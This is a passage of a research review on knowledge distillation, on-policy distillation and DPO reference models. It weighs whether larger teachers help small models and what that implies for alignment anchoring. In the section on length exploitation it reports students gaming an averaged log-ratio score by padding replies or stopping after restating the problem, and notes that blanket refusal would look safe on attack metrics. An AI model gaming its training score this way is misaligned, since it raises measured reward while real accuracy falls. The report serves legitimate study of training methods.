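Distillation from teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters helped consistently on 11 tasks. On eight of these, the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher, and its advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew, as expected if there is a capacity gap. The same pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks with short- and long-reasoning teachers, and on one of five with Gemma 2 teachers of 9 and 27 billion parameters.

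Eight out of eleven is a lot for a paper whose main message is that the gap does not consistently dominate, but each task had only about 100 test questions, and most results came from a single training run. In repeat runs of four representative tasks with three random seeds, no gap held up across seeds. Choosing the "wrong" teacher also made little difference to the average score. Across all 15 tasks and four student sizes, students of the 72-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.95 and students of the 14-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.49.

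Restricting the data to problems that both teachers had solved reversed this order, with the larger teacher's students scoring 64.34 and the smaller teacher's 65.70. This looks like a mild capacity gap, which the larger teacher's extra correct solutions more than made up for when the data was unrestricted. On one task, completing sequences of brackets, the larger teacher solved 90 training problems and the smaller one 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. Equalising the data cut the difference to 3.25 points.

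Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to check first that distillation beats the untrained student, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if the candidates differ substantially. The check seems clearly right, because on a counting task just below their 30-point threshold, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 82% before distillation and at most 56% after learning from any of four teachers. The evidence for preferring stronger teachers comes mainly from two tasks, and their advantage is mainly due to extra data. That advantage may not carry over to training with a KL penalty, which gives the student a signal on every prompt whether or not the teacher is right.

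The evidence still supports a modest effect of teacher size, strongest in students below about 3 billion parameters, and a less certain effect of long reasoning. In the new tests, the 0.5-billion-parameter students taught by the long-reasoning teacher even stayed ahead under every limit on answer length.

### Why would a better teacher teach worse?

The student may be too small to represent what the teacher does. *Distillation Scaling Laws* gives a mathematical example of how this could make a stronger teacher produce a worse student, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the thing to learn has four components, each of strength 1, and the student can represent only the first. The squares of the strengths a teacher learns can add up to at most 1. A narrow teacher that can represent only the first component learns it at full strength, and so does its student. A broader teacher learns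 all four at strength 0.5. The broader teacher's own error is lower (1 instead of 1.73), but its student learns the first component at only 0.5 and has a higher error (1.80 instead of 1.73).

This depends on the limited budget, because if the broader teacher could learn all four components at full strength, its student would do as well as the narrow teacher's. A student's lack of capacity therefore explains why it stops improving, but for the student to get worse, the teacher must also get worse at the part the student can learn. It is unclear whether large language models get worse at that part as they improve overall. The paper found the same rise and fall in small neural networks on an artificial puzzle that mixed easy and hard cases, even when the teacher's size stayed fixed and only its training data grew. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* offers a more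 general argument, in which a bound on the student's error grows with the capacity gap, but the error itself may not grow with the bound.

A pure capacity limit does not easily explain the re-examination's results. A student that scored higher before distillation than after it can represent the higher-scoring policy, so something other than capacity must have lowered its score.

Perhaps the student could represent a better policy but does not reach it through training. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that runs with fewer parameter updates did less damage on mathematics, which suggests that training had pushed the models too far from a good starting point. They note that this does not rule out other causes. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* cites related work in which long solutions produced larger gradients, the signals that determine how far each update moves the parameters. The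 success of teacher assistants in image models also seems to fit this explanation, since an assistant changes how the student is trained without changing its capacity. However, it also changes the training target, because the student imitates the assistant.

The third possibility is that the teacher's writing style is unfamiliar to the student. Li and colleagues fine-tuned students on long reasoning or on a large teacher's solutions, and the tokens whose ranking changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". This shows what the students picked up, but not that the style harmed them.

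A more direct test is to change the teacher's style and keep everything else the same. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. It used reinforcement learning to move a 3-billion-parameter teacher towards reasoning to which its 0.5-billion-parameter student assigned high probability, while also rewarding correct answers. The teacher's average on four reasoning benchmarks barely changed, from 67.9 to 69.4. The student scored 33.1 before distillation, 39.2 after distillation from the original teacher, and 45.5 after distillation from the adapted one.

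Neither model's size had changed, so the student had the capacity to learn more than the original teacher had taught it. The method also penalised long-winded reasoning, so some of the gain may come from shorter reasoning. Adapting the teacher to the student can also go too far. Training the teacher only to match the student's probabilities raised its student's accuracy on questions about dates from 30.2% to 38.5% and then lowered it to 29.0%, as the teacher's own accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 43.8%.

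A stronger teacher's solutions are not always more surprising to the student. In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) taught a 0.5-billion-parameter student with teachers of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On hard problems, the largest teacher's solutions were the least surprising to the student, and the student learned most from them. On easy problems, the 3-billion-parameter teacher worked best. But the margins between the two larger teachers were only 0.4 and 0.8 points on a test of about 1,300 questions, and could easily be due to chance.

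Of the three explanations, a teacher style that is foreign to the student has the most direct experimental support in language models, and a simple lack of student capacity has the least. This is fairly encouraging for developers, because a teacher's style and a training schedule are easier to change than a student's size.

Overconfidence, the explanation from image models, has less support in language models. Developers can flatten a teacher's probabilities by raising a setting called the temperature, which should help if overconfidence is the problem. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found that leaving the probabilities unchanged worked best. It suggests that earlier studies got different results because they reused the same training data many times.

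### Is ten times larger too large?

Other results show that no fixed ratio of teacher size to student size, including the 2.5 rule, holds in general. By that rule, a teacher ten times the student's size is four times the recommended size. Yet a 3-billion-parameter student did no worse with a 72-billion-parameter teacher, 24 times its size, than with a teacher of its own size. In the re-examination, both teachers were at least 28 times the size of the smallest student, and distillation still helped on most tasks.

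A teacher may also be "too large" because it produces a worse student than some smaller teacher would, or because it produces a worse student than no teacher would. The capacity gap concerns the first case, which matters to a developer who can choose among several aligned models. A developer with only one needs to know whether using it is worse than using no teacher. The only way to find out is to measure the small model before and after training and compare it with the same model trained without the larger one.

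To show that a teacher's size makes its students worse, an experiment would need to compare teachers of different sizes but similar ability, and teachers of similar size but different ability. The student would have to be an independently trained model, since a pruned copy of the teacher would also carry damage from pruning. Each student would need to be trained with the settings that work best for its teacher, until its progress levels off. The experiment would also need several repeated runs, because many of the differences reported so far are only a point or two.

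Even then, the ratio would apply only to the behaviour the experiment measured. A small model might be unable to follow a large model's mathematics but still learn to refuse the same obviously harmful requests. To support a claim about anchoring, an experiment would have to train the small model with both the KL penalty and the reward, then count the harmful requests it answers and the harmless ones it refuses.

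## Why can a stronger teacher fail when it grades the small model's own text?

Most of the capacity-gap studies trained students on text that the students hadn't written. A KL penalty instead applies to the small model's own text, so the larger model has to assign probabilities to sentences it might never have produced. On-policy distillation is the most similar well-studied method, because the teacher also scores text that the student writes, but researchers have tested it mostly on mathematics.

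### How on-policy distillation works

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes a reply to a prompt, drawing each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each of those tokens, given the prompt and everything the student had written up to that point.
3. For each token, the program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. This log-ratio serves as the token's reward.
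4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive log-ratios more probable and tokens with negative ones less probable.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is about +1.1. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is about −3.9. The average reward is the negative of the reverse KL.

The method needs fairly little compute because the large model doesn't generate any text. It computes all the probabilities in one pass over the student's text, and the student doesn't have to finish its reply.

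The log-ratio measures how plausible the next token is under the teacher, given the text so far, whether or not that text is right. In an example from Thinking Machines, a 4-billion-parameter student was asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave low probability to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, so those tokens received large penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from what the student had already written.

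### The case for it

Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model, trained only to predict text, on solutions to 400,000 prompts. The model then scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. By extrapolation, continued fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation took 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to produce the fine-tuning data.

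The Qwen3 team had reported a similar result. Reinforcement learning raised a model's AIME score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

These results are strong evidence for the method but weaker evidence for using a large teacher. Thinking Machines planned to use a 32-billion-parameter teacher but reports using an 8-billion-parameter one, the same size as the student, because it worked slightly better.

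### A stronger teacher that taught nothing

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested two teachers on the same student, R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the student model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. The other, R1-Distill-7B, was a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family and scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and JustRL-1.5B when trained with that teacher, but gained nothing when trained with the stronger R1-Distill-7B.

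Two later studies repeated the comparison. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, measured gains of 8.1 points from JustRL-1.5B and 0.2 from R1-Distill-7B. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, found 12.0 and 2.8 points, so the larger teacher isn't always useless, but it is consistently much worse. They also tested five other pairs, for 200 updates each:

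| Student | Teacher | Largest fall in reverse KL | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (programming) | The student after reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B (programming) | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 65.1% | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | The student after reinforcement learning (JustRL-1.5B) | 96.3% | 12.0 | 71% |
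| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B after reinforcement learning (Skywork-7B) | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 16% |

The only teachers that students came close to matching were those that developers had made from the students. But the largest gain in the table, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher, even though the student closed less than half of the gap with that teacher. For a developer who cares about the finished model, the gain is the better measure, because the share of the gap closed overstates the value of weak teachers.

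Extra reinforcement learning also made larger teachers more useful. To explain this, Li and colleagues propose that the teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and must have learned something that the student's own training did not cover. R1-Distill-7B was trained with the same data and recipe as its smaller version, so it may have scored higher only because it fitted that data better.

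A teacher can help without being able to solve the training problems. Yang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B on 7,000 problems that both teachers had failed and, separately, on 7,000 that both had solved, judging each teacher by a single attempt. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student's score rose by 6.1 points after training on the failed problems and 4.4 after training on the solved ones. With R1-Distill-7B, the changes were 0.0 and −0.6. The student seems to learn a general way of working, which the teacher follows whether or not it reaches the right answer.

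### Reverse distillation

Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They distilled JustRL-1.5B, a student that reinforcement learning had already improved, toward its earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B. The student lost all the gains from reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because it was trained to match the old model.

The next experiment used R1-Distill-7B, which scored slightly higher than the student, as the teacher. The student's score fell to the same level as with the previous teacher, along an almost identical path. The two teachers differed in size and score, but on the student's text they apparently gave high probability to nearly the same next tokens.

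A benchmark score measures how often a model reaches the right answer when it writes the whole solution. On-policy distillation instead uses the teacher's probabilities for individual tokens in a solution the student wrote, and these can be poor guidance even when the teacher's benchmark score is high.

### Watching the overlap

Li and colleagues track training with the overlap ratio, which is the share of the student's 16 most probable next tokens that are also among the teacher's 16 most probable, averaged over positions in the student's text. In successful training with JustRL-1.5B, the ratio rose from about 72% to over 91%. With R1-Distill-7B, it stayed flat.

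The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability. Training on them alone worked nearly as well as training on all of the small model's top 16 tokens, while training on only the unshared tokens worked much worse. So training mostly shifts probability among tokens that are already likely under both models. A behaviour that the small model almost never shows would be hard to teach this way.

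The overlap at the start of training is much less informative, and it predicted the gain poorly across the ten student–teacher pairs that Yang and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that a low starting divergence can mean that a teacher is easy to follow, but also that it has little to add. Zhao and colleagues report that R1-Distill-1.5B began with a reverse KL of 0.136 from R1-Distill-7B and 0.455 from JustRL-1.5B, yet it learned less from R1-Distill-7B.

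Yang and colleagues could better predict how much a student would gain from a teacher by comparing where the two models are uncertain. They measured the entropy of both models' next-token probabilities at every position in the student's text and correlated the two series. The lower this correlation was before training, the more the student gained, and ranking by it put all five candidate teachers in the correct order for both students. However, they tested only ten teacher-student pairs, all on mathematics.

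They also tested whether the student could learn from this uncertainty alone. They built an artificial teacher that kept R1-Distill-1.5B's ranking of tokens but copied JustRL-1.5B's entropy at every position. After 100 updates, the student had gained 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 from the real JustRL-1.5B. Some of the student's gain therefore came from learning where to keep several tokens likely, rather than which tokens to prefer.

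### Why does learning stall?

When a student stops improving before it matches its teacher, the evidence does not show whether the student has reached the limit of its capacity or training stopped working before that limit.

In the failing run with R1-Distill-7B, Li and colleagues saw large disagreements on individual tokens but small gradients. They suggest that the signals from different positions push the parameters in conflicting directions and largely cancel when summed. Testing this would require comparing the gradients of individual tokens, which they have not done.

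Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in several runs with larger teachers. Their estimate of the learning signal, the squared gradient relative to the remaining divergence, fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the divergence remained. The estimate is noisy, and they do not claim to know why the signal weakens. No run, including the successful ones, changed the student's parameters by more than 0.1%. All the runs used the same learning rate, so a higher one or longer training might reduce the divergence further.

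The student's capacity still seems to matter. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that among small students, the smaller ones stayed further below the teacher. On the hardest benchmark, students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that used long reasoning reached at most a tenth of the teacher's single-attempt accuracy.

### Long replies wear out the teacher's advantage

A stronger teacher can also fail because the student's text is unfamiliar to it. Li and colleagues collected student solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. In solutions that long, the student's reasoning had probably gone wrong, so the teacher's advantage may shrink more slowly on ordinary text.

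Training with limits of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens per reply produced the best students. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, the overlap ratio collapsed late in training. At the 15,000-token limit, high uncertainty appeared first at the ends of replies and then spread toward the beginning.

*Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called local teachability collapse. Late in a reply, the teacher still differs from the student on average, but the log-ratios become increasingly similar across tokens. If every token has a log-ratio of about −0.3, the student learns little about which tokens to change.

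They measure this by taking the student's four most probable tokens at each position and computing the gap between the teacher's highest and second-highest scores among those four. They average this gap over each sentence and test whether it drops during the reply. If it does, they ignore the teacher's signal from that point on. In half of the replies with such a drop, it came within the first 13% of the text.

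The teacher had 30 billion parameters and averaged 62.2% on five mathematics benchmarks. The smallest student, with 1.7 billion parameters, rose from 24.9% to 36.8% with ordinary on-policy distillation and to 40.1% with the early stop. Much simpler rules did nearly as well. Stopping every reply after 4,096 tokens gave 39.4%, and stopping at random points gave 38.0%. Stopping supervision early seems to matter more than exactly where it stops.

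The same experiment shows that the method can work despite a large difference in size. The teacher had about 18 times as many parameters as this student, and the student still gained 12 points without any special treatment. But larger students closed more of the gap to the same teacher. The 1.7-billion-parameter student closed 32% of it, compared with 64% for a 4-billion-parameter student and 68% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

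### Does the teacher's signal favour correct replies?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, propose another test of a teacher. For each reply y that the student writes, let d(y) be the average log-ratio over its tokens. The teacher's informativeness is

I = E[ d(y) | y is correct ] − E[ d(y) | y is wrong ]

The teacher's signal favours the student's correct replies over its wrong ones when *I* is positive, but training tends to reinforce the wrong ones when *I* is negative.

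They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers: a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model, each with and without extra reinforcement learning. The strongest teacher, the 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, produced the worst student in their training curves, and its informativeness stayed negative. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning produced the best student. Its informativeness also started negative but later became positive, so measuring it only before training would have counted against the best teacher.

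The size of this failure is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. In the text, the strongest teacher's student stays near 2% on the 2025 AIME, but the results table gives 9.4% for the same pair, or 13.5% with a correction to the training signal. In the table, this student averaged 26.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 28.1% for the student of the smaller reinforcement-trained teacher. The untrained student scored 4.5%, so if the table is right, the strongest teacher still improved its student, though slightly less than the smaller teacher did.

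Informativeness doesn't explain the original puzzle either. Li and colleagues compared average log-ratios for correct and wrong replies by R1-Distill-1.5B. A randomly chosen correct reply scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, and 75% of the time with R1-Distill-7B, which taught the student nothing. A teacher's signal can therefore favour correct replies without producing helpful updates.

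### Two findings about a 4-billion-parameter teacher

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got a good result from a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' result, but the two teachers were different models. Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Base. Wang and colleagues appear to have applied it to the ordinary Qwen3-4B, which Qwen's developers had already post-trained, or trained further to turn the base model into an assistant.

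| 1.7B student | 4B teacher before its reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Li and colleagues: better student than with the ordinary post-trained 4B model |
| Base | Post-trained | Wang and colleagues: worse student than with a reinforcement-trained 1.7B model |
| Post-trained | Post-trained | Zhao and colleagues: gain of 22.8 points |
| Post-trained | Post-trained | Wang and colleagues: slightly better student than with the 1.7B model |

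The results are consistent with each other if a teacher works best when its training before reinforcement learning resembles the student's. A base student would then learn more easily from a teacher derived from a base model, and a post-trained student could learn from a post-trained one. This explanation agrees with Li and colleagues' view that the two models need compatible ways of reasoning.

This remains a guess, since nobody has tried both 4-billion-parameter teachers on the same student under the same conditions. The two papers also used different training problems and different length limits, 7,168 tokens for Li and colleagues and 16,384 for Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues saw training become unstable in a range that includes the longer limit.

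### How students exploit length

Wang and colleagues also found that when the training score is an average of the log-ratios over a reply's tokens, the student can improve the score by changing the reply's length.

Suppose a wrong solution has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of −60, for an average of −0.6. If the student adds 900 filler tokens on which the two models agree, the average becomes −0.06, although the solution is no better. The student may also get a positive average by restating the problem and stopping before the harder steps, where the teacher might disagree.

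In training, one student's replies grew until they hit the length limit, and another's shrank to a few safe words. In both cases the average score rose as accuracy fell. Averaging creates this loophole, so Thinking Machines' claim that reverse KL is "unhackable" holds only for the divergence between complete replies. Padding leaves the total of −60 unchanged, and a teacher would almost never stop after restating the problem.

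Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by limiting extreme log-ratios. Cutting the ratios off at a fixed value worked better with the 4-billion-parameter teacher and raised the base student's average from 26.7% to 28.1%. With the smaller reinforcement-trained teacher, compressing them with a logarithm worked better and raised the student's average from 28.1% to 30.4%.

In a safety test, a student that stops after restating the request would have a very low attack success rate, as would a model that refuses everything.

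### A cold start, and a reward

If the student and teacher reason too differently, a developer can first fine-tune the student on text the teacher wrote. Li and colleagues call this an off-policy cold start. They had a 4-billion-parameter teacher write 200,000 solutions, removed the unfinished and repetitive ones, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the rest before on-policy distillation. The model started distillation with a higher overlap ratio and finished with clearly better scores than the same model without the cold start. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training, which the comparison model did not get.

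Zhao and colleagues tried the same cold start on two other pairs, and it did not help. The students finished at 40.2% and 22.6%, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% when they went straight to on-policy distillation. The students' starting points may explain why Li and colleagues got a different result. Their student was a base model with much to learn about how an assistant lays out a solution, while Zhao and colleagues' students had already been through post-training, so a cold start had less mismatch to correct.

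A much easier adjustment is to match the prompts to those used in the teacher's training. When Li and colleagues rephrased the instructions around each problem this way, the student recovered about 85% of the teacher's performance, up from about 80%. Using the problems from the teacher's training also helped, but made the student's output less varied.

The set-up is closest to anchoring when it also includes a reward for correct answers. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave that reward and the teacher's grading equal weight, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning and students of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Scores rose quickly, then declined late in training. The paper suggests that the student settles near the teacher's behaviour so early that the reward can no longer move it far.

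Its remedy lets the teacher influence only the replies that earn an above-average reward, and gives more of the credit within them to tokens the teacher favours. This raised R1-Distill-1.5B's average from 31.7% to 40.0%, compared with 35.3% for plain on-policy distillation. The decline with the equal mixture also fits the KDRL experiment on anchoring with a reward, where the student did best when β shrank during training, so a teacher penalty seems most useful early on.

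### What carries over to alignment

We shouldn't expect the numbers from these experiments to carry over to alignment, because they come from mathematics and a little programming. Refusing a harmful request is probably easier to teach this way than solving a hard problem, because a refusal usually shows in the first few words, when the teacher's context contains little of the student's text. The problems with 16,000-token replies therefore matter more for long reasoning and for agents than for refusals. Some studies have tested on-policy distillation on safety directly, and they are better evidence of whether refusals transfer.

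The risk of erasure applies here much more directly, because it follows from the objective. A KL penalty pulls the small model toward whatever the larger one does on the training prompts, including where the small model was already better. Reverse distillation shows that this can happen even when the larger model scores higher.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has trained a small model to decline requests for drug doses 95% of the time, and then anchors it to a larger general-purpose model that declines them 20% of the time. If there is no separate reward, or the reward model scores declining and answering equally, the best policy under the penalty also declines 20% of the time, and the company's training is lost. With β at 0.1, declining would have to score 0.43 points higher than answering to keep the rate at 95%. A difference of 0.2 points would bring it down to 65%.

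The same pull can also restore a behaviour. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter assistant on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling it toward its own earlier version then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

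In that experiment, the prompts were general chat requests, which the earlier version handled better than the later one. They were unrelated to the documents, so the penalty was unlikely to erase the new knowledge. In the reverse-distillation experiment, the prompts were mathematics problems, the area in which the student had improved on its earlier version. A developer may therefore be able to limit erasure by applying the penalty only to prompts on which the larger model behaves better.

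Two other papers suggest the same for reasoning. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) sorts problems by how often the student and teacher solve them, and warns that matching the teacher may do harm where the student is stronger. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that direct distillation from weaker models degrades the student's existing general abilities. In alignment, the "weaker" model would be the one that behaves worse on a given kind of prompt, which could easily be the larger one.

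A teacher probably also needs to offer something new when the goal is safe behaviour, although nobody has tested this. If a larger model went through the same safety training as the small one, its size alone may add little. A larger model with better safety training would have more to teach, provided the small model can learn from it.

Developers could adapt informativeness to check this with few resources. They would collect the small model's own replies to harmful and harmless requests, label each as good or bad behaviour, and subtract the larger model's average log-ratio on the bad replies from its average on the good ones. A positive difference would not guarantee success, as R1-Distill-7B shows. But if the difference stayed negative as training went on, the larger model would be favouring the small model's worse replies, and the developers should stop using it as an anchor for those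 requests.

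## Does a larger reference model help in preference training?

Preference training is closer to alignment than the mathematics experiments, because it uses data on which of two responses people, or a model standing in for them, preferred. In DPO, a common form of preference training, the reference is normally a copy of the small model from before this training, but developers can use a larger model instead.

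DPO avoids a separate reward model with a step of algebra, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the policy in terms of the reward. Rearranged, it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The usual model of human choices says that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Substituting the formula for r removes Z(x), which is the same for both responses. Let Δ be a model's margin on a pair, meaning the log-probability it gives the better response minus the log-probability it gives the worse one. DPO then minimises the average over all pairs of

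loss = −log σ( β · (Δ_policy − Δ_ref) )

Training pushes Δ_policy up. For a given β, the strength of the push from each pair is proportional to

weight = σ( −β · (Δ_policy − Δ_ref) )

If the reference is a copy of the policy, the two margins are equal at first and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With any other reference, pairs have different weights from the first step onward. The table gives the weight of a pair on which the policy has no preference yet (Δ_policy = 0).

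| Reference's margin | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 (strongly prefers the better response) | 0.55 | 0.88 | Nearly 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −20 (strongly prefers the worse response) | 0.45 | 0.12 | Nearly 0 |

If the reference ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 20, the policy's margin has to pass 20 before the pair's weight falls below 0.5. If the reference ranks the pair wrongly, the policy's margin is already above the reference's, so the pair has little effect on training. Margins of 20 are easy to reach because Δ adds up the log-probabilities of every token in responses that may be hundreds of tokens long.

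At a β of 1 or more, the weight works almost like a switch. Training raises the policy's margin on a pair until it roughly equals the reference's, then nearly stops. Pairs where the policy's margin is already higher have almost no effect. At a β of 0.01, the choice of reference barely affects the weight at first.

In theory, DPO with a larger reference model has the same optimal policy as maximizing reward with a KL penalty toward that model. In practice, DPO gets much less information from the larger model, because it uses only one number from the reference for each pair of existing responses, whereas a KL penalty compares the two models at every token of the small model's own text. A developer can compute these numbers once before training starts, so a large reference adds little compute.

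### Two small models and three references

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* is the most direct test of a stronger reference. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b, on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 response pairs. For references, they used a copy of the model being trained, a stronger model of the same size (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2) and a model ten times larger (Llama-3-70B-Instruct), and they tried several values of β with each. The table gives the best length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores and the β that produced each one.

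| Reference (its own score) | mistral-7b | tulu-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| Own copy | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 10.46 (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (20.55) | 20.25 (β = 1) | 7.85 (β = 1) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40) | 15.37 (β = 0.01) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

The strongest reference did not produce the best mistral-7b, and the reference that helped mistral-7b most left tulu-2-7b worse than before training. With β at 0.1 or below, training tulu-2-7b with that reference failed completely, and the paper lists the results only as "degenerate".

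Averaged over the two students, using the 70-billion-parameter model as the reference gave a score of 13.3, and using a copy of each student gave 13.4. The larger reference raised tulu-2-7b's score by 0.7 points, or about six of the benchmark's 804 instructions. With mistral-7b, it did best at a β of 0.01, where a reference has little influence, and scored only 9.59 at a β of 1, where the influence is strong.

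The paper's explanation is that a reference must be similar to the model being trained. Mistral-7b and the Mistral reference came from the same base model, and tulu-2-7b was built on Llama 2, a predecessor of Llama 3. The explanation is plausible and agrees with the later finding that on-policy distillation works best with teachers derived from the student. But it is based on only four combinations of model and reference, and the researchers did not measure similarity. They suggest using KL divergence but warn that the estimates would be very noisy. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also divide text into tokens differently, so they are similar only in a loose sense. The difference in tokens did no obvious harm because DPO needs only the total log-probability of each response, whereas a token-by-token KL penalty normally needs a shared vocabulary.

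The experiment provides even less evidence about the effect of size. The only larger reference also came from a different generation of models, so the effects of size and model family can't be separated. A cleaner test would use references of several sizes from one family.

The shift in the best β is more informative. Before training, mistral-7b gave the better response the higher probability in only 43.5% of validation pairs. With a copy of itself as the reference, it needs a small β to move away from these mistakes. It ranked 60.5% of pairs correctly at a β of 0.01, but only 49.5% at 0.1. A good outside reference already ranks more pairs correctly, so a strong pull toward it can help. At a β of 1, training mostly raises the policy's margins to match the reference's, and mistral-7b scored nearly the same as the Mistral reference.

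The larger β does not depend on the reference being a larger model, or even a different one. The researchers used the mistral-7b that DPO had already improved as the reference for training the original mistral-7b again. The best β was still 1, and the score was 16.75, compared with the reference's 16.24. This reference, which had learned from the same pairs, added about half a point, while the Mistral reference, which had different training, added four points.

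Compared with using a copy of the model as the reference, removing the reference lowered the score to 12.84 and made responses about twice as long. A reference is therefore useful even if the model can't learn anything new from it.

Language models wrote UltraFeedback's responses and GPT-4 scored them, so training on it is, according to the paper, already a form of distillation from more capable models. The data may already contain some of what a larger reference model could offer.

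### Later tests

The closest successor to this 2024 study found even less benefit from choosing the reference carefully. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model with each of seven references, ranging from a copy of itself to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-Medium. They used 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, 5,000 from SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety.

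Six of the seven references gave similar results. Phi-3-Medium, the largest, gave the worst. It was also the most overconfident on these pairs and often ranked them wrongly, a combination that should be harmful according to the weight formula. References that ranked pairs more accurately produced slightly better students on SafeRLHF (a correlation of 0.25). On UltraFeedback the correlation was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.31, which is too imprecise to show whether accuracy helped or hurt.

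Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference is mainly a check that the model still writes coherent text, and that nearly all the learning comes from the preference pairs. They compare it to ridge regression, a statistical method that stabilizes estimates by pulling them all toward zero, even though nobody thinks zero is the right answer.

Their set-up may understate the reference's role. They divided each log-probability by the length of the response, which turns a margin of 20 between two 200-token responses into 0.1. Unless β is much larger to compensate, margins that small hardly change the weights. They did not tune β fully, and the earlier study saw its biggest gain from an outside reference at a fairly high β. They also measured how often the trained model ranked new pairs correctly but did not judge the text it wrote. Better ranking may not mean better text, since mistral-7b's ranking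 accuracy and AlpacaEval score moved in opposite directions when β fell from 0.01 to 0.005.

Combining several larger models does not seem to help either. On SafeRLHF, every method that mixed the seven references did worse than DPO with any of the six good ones alone. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the references pull the policy in conflicting directions.

*Pre-DPO* (2025) supports a narrower use of an outside reference, in which a "guiding" reference has already been through preference training. It reports better AlpacaEval 2 scores than other training schemes with the same computing budget. When the researchers split the preference data in half, a guiding reference worked better on the half it had trained on than on the other. A reference trained on the pairs can give more weight to the ones worth learning from. A developer who wants to use a larger reference might therefore do better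 to train it on the same pairs first, though *Pre-DPO* does not establish this for models of different sizes.

### Transferring only what alignment changed

A developer who has versions of the larger model from before and after alignment training can try to separate the effects of that training from the other differences between the large and small models. The ratio π_aligned/π_unaligned is above 1 for tokens that alignment made more probable and below 1 for tokens it made less probable. Anything the two versions share cancels out.

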